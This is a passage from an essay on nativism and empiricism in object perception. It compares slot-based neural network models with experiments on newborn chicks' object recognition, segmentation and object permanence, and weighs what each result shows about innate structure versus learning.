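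The objection is stronger when applied to how researchers selected designs. They used annotations to choose settings and further developed the designs that scored well, so the surviving designs reflect what people count as objects, even if no network was ever given an outline. Dittadi and colleagues point out that one could instead define the faces and edges of solids as the objects and derive the shapes from them. Researchers with that aim might have kept different designs.

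A nativist could answer that natural selection plays a similar role in evolution. Animals that could tell food and predators from the background presumably left more offspring, so selection may have preserved their visual systems for much the same reason that researchers kept slot models. This makes the comparison with minds closer but changes the conclusion. The structure would produce objects because selection had fitted it to a world that already contained them.

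### What "innate" means in a network

Every network starts with some structure, so the presence of structure doesn't settle the dispute between nativism and empiricism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language* notes that empiricists no longer defend a "blank slate", and that the dispute is about whether innate systems are dedicated to particular subjects or flexible enough to serve many. Robert Long's *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly distinguishes nativist systems, which start with some domain-specific features, from empiricist systems, which start with only domain-general ones.

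Slot models differ in how specific their structure is to objects. Slot Attention's competition rule is fairly general, since it could group notes in a recording as readily as patches in a picture. The preference for compact regions that Chakravarthy and colleagues added is specific to space. OPPLE's rule that everything inside a mask moves together comes close to a principle about objects. Because Slot Attention's structure isn't specifically about objects, its success on CLEVR would give little support to the view that knowledge of objects is innate, even if the structure fully explained that success.

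The slot module in DINOSAUR has DINO features from the start, but the DINO network learned them from photographs. Whether the features count as innate or learned therefore depends on when one takes the system to begin. The same difficulty arises for brains, which are active before birth.

Long also distinguishes two claims that people often conflate: that nativism is the only possible approach to human-level AI, and that it is the most practical one. He rejects the first. Arguments for it rely on an analogy with human children, who learn from limited evidence, but AI systems often have far more data. He also considers evolution a compelling argument against it. On the practical question, he sees a trade-off between building knowledge in and letting a system learn or evolve it. He judges the empiricist approach much more viable because methods that exploit large amounts of data and computation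 keep outperforming those that rely on built-in knowledge.

These conclusions are about what engineers can build. Infants don't have a dataset of 142 million photographs to learn from, so a method that works for engineers may be unavailable to infants.

### Innate principles, general learning and mixed views

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants perceive objects using innate systems for representing and tracking them. Susan Carey holds a related view, that representations of objects are part of an innate "core cognition" that later learning builds on. In favour of these views, young infants use motion to decide what belongs together before they use colour and texture, which suggests a selective system. Margolis and Laurence argue more generally, in *In Defense of Nativism*, that neither nativism nor its rivals should be presumed correct, and that the existing evidence makes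 nativism the most promising framework for studying the mind.

Nativists accept that learning happens. In *5 myths about learning and innateness*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stresses what the biologist Peter Marler called innately guided learning. For example, an animal that falls ill soon after tasting something will avoid that taste for a long time, because it has a mechanism for learning that specific kind of lesson.

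Empiricists reply that early experience contains more information than nativists assume. A baby that turns its head or picks up a toy produces a long sequence of related views that show how the toy's appearance changes with position. A general learning method might pick out objects from such sequences without any innate principle about objects.

Other views lie in between. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner argues that the achievements of deep learning support a moderate empiricism, with more explanatory resources than the version its critics usually attack. The answer may also differ between abilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* allows. A person could be born with a system for tracking objects but learn to recognise them from new angles.

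### Chicks and networks with the same visual experience

Researchers can't control everything a human infant sees, but they can with chicks, which walk on their first day. They hatch the chicks in darkness and raise each one alone in a chamber where screens show the only objects it sees. A chick imprints on the first object it meets and tries to stay near it. If the chick later spends more time beside that object than beside a new one, it has recognised the original object.

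*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared 35 chicks from an earlier study with neural networks that had no slots. Each chick spent a week with one object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks recognised it from eleven new ranges of viewpoints. The researchers rebuilt the chicks' chambers in a video-game engine, moved a virtual agent through them and trained the networks on images from its camera. They then tested whether a simple classifier could use a network's features to distinguish the two test objects in views on which the classifier had not trained. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent; guessing would score 50.

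| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from successive frames | 52.5 | 77.2 |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 60.1 | 88.9 |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 76.1 | 80.3 |

The untrained network with 34 layers does almost as well as the trained network with four. Built-in structure and learning can therefore substitute for each other on this task, so a chick's success doesn't show how much each contributed.

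The networks could learn even from views of a single object in a white room. The researchers used up to 80,000 images, which they roughly equate with four hours of a chick's life. Networks trained on footage from cameras that people wore on their heads in ordinary surroundings generally did about as well.

The earlier study concluded that newborn brains contain machinery for recognising objects from any angle. Pandey and colleagues, who include that study's author, withdraw this conclusion and now propose that newborns have general machinery for learning from sequences of images. The sufficiency result removes a reason for positing an innate ability, but it doesn't prove that chicks learn as the networks do.

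The comparison somewhat favors the classifier over the chicks. The classifier learned from labels and usually saw both objects from eleven of the twelve viewpoint ranges. When it saw only one range, it did worse but still beat chance. In a version without labels, a decoder learned to rebuild images of only the imprinted object. It then rebuilt that object more accurately than the new one in four of the five networks tested.

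Object recognition in chicks also depends on the kind of visual experience they have. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* reports that chicks raised with solid-looking objects learned to recognise them, while chicks raised with line drawings of the same objects did not.

### Separating an object from its background

Recognizing an object in a white room doesn't require much grouping, because the object is the only thing on the screen. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) compares chicks and artificial agents on a task that requires more grouping. Each subject was raised with one object rotating in front of one background picture, then had to choose that object over a new one on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds.

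The object and the background always appeared together in training, so a learner that relied only on what occurs together should have treated them as one thing. The chicks recognised their object on every background. The artificial agents, which learned from a reward for keeping the object large in their field of view, all failed to do so. The basic agents, which had a small convolutional network and no slots, did no better than chance when both test objects appeared on the familiar background or both on new ones.

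This is better evidence for built-in structure than the recognition study, because it concerns the grouping itself. But the failure of some learning methods doesn't show that every general method would fail. Unlike the networks that Pandey and colleagues trained, the agents also learned from a reward, and their training gave them no direct reason to ignore the background.

Besides co-occurrence, the chicks had motion as a cue, since the object turned while the background stayed still. *One-Shot Object Parsing in Newborn Chicks* reports that chicks can separate the first object they see from a natural background but that, like human infants, they need motion cues to develop this ability.

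### Object permanence despite contrary experience

An animal with object permanence expects things to keep existing when they go out of sight. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised eight chicks with a virtual object that was never hidden. When the object later moved behind one of two screens, all eight chicks spent more of the next minute near that screen than near the other. Seven of the eight also succeeded when a screen moved in front of the object and carried it to one side.

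Eight other chicks watched an object disappear and return thousands of times before the test. For four of them, it always returned from behind the screen where it had disappeared, and for the other four, from behind the opposite screen. The second pattern was just as predictable, so a flexible learner could have adapted to it. All eight chicks still searched where the object had disappeared. The groups are very small, but the researchers collected many trials from each chick, and every chick showed the same preference.

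The result counts against the view that chicks learn object permanence by seeing objects reappear, but it doesn't show that experience is irrelevant. Wood and colleagues cite an earlier finding that chicks develop impaired object permanence if their object jumps visibly from place to place.

The results also suggest an origin that is neither clearly innate nor clearly learned from experience. Before birth, waves of activity spread across the retina, and each wave is a bounded patch that moves along a continuous path. A brain that strengthens connections between cells active in close succession could learn from these waves to expect things to be continuous. It would have learned this from activity it generated itself, before it saw anything. A critical period that ends this learning early could explain why later experience had so little effect.

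The LessWrong commentary *Woods' new preprint on object permanence* divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch, such as the cortex, and parts that don't, such as the brainstem. One explanation it considers is that the learning parts have a bias towards permanence. A fixed circuit elsewhere could produce the same behaviour, and the chicks' choices don't show which is responsible.

### From a network's errors to an animal's

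To support conclusion 4, a study would have to show that a slot model and an animal with the same experience also make the same mistakes. Pandey and colleagues compared networks with chicks in this way for recognition. Nearly all of their networks that learned from successive frames did well and badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks, and matched the chicks' average about as closely as a typical chick did.

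The known grouping errors of slot models mostly differ from those of infants. Slot models that reconstruct pixels tend to group by colour, which the infants in the rod experiments ignored. Models that learn from motion are closer to the infants, but their designers built in that reliance on motion.

Researchers could run a sharper test using the chamber with the misleading screens. They could train a video model such as SAVi on footage in which the object always returns from the wrong side, then measure where its slot places the hidden object. If the slot placed the object behind the opposite screen, the model would have adapted to evidence that did not change the chicks' expectations. If the slot still placed it behind the original screen, researchers could remove the step that passes each slot to the next frame and see whether the expectation disappeared.
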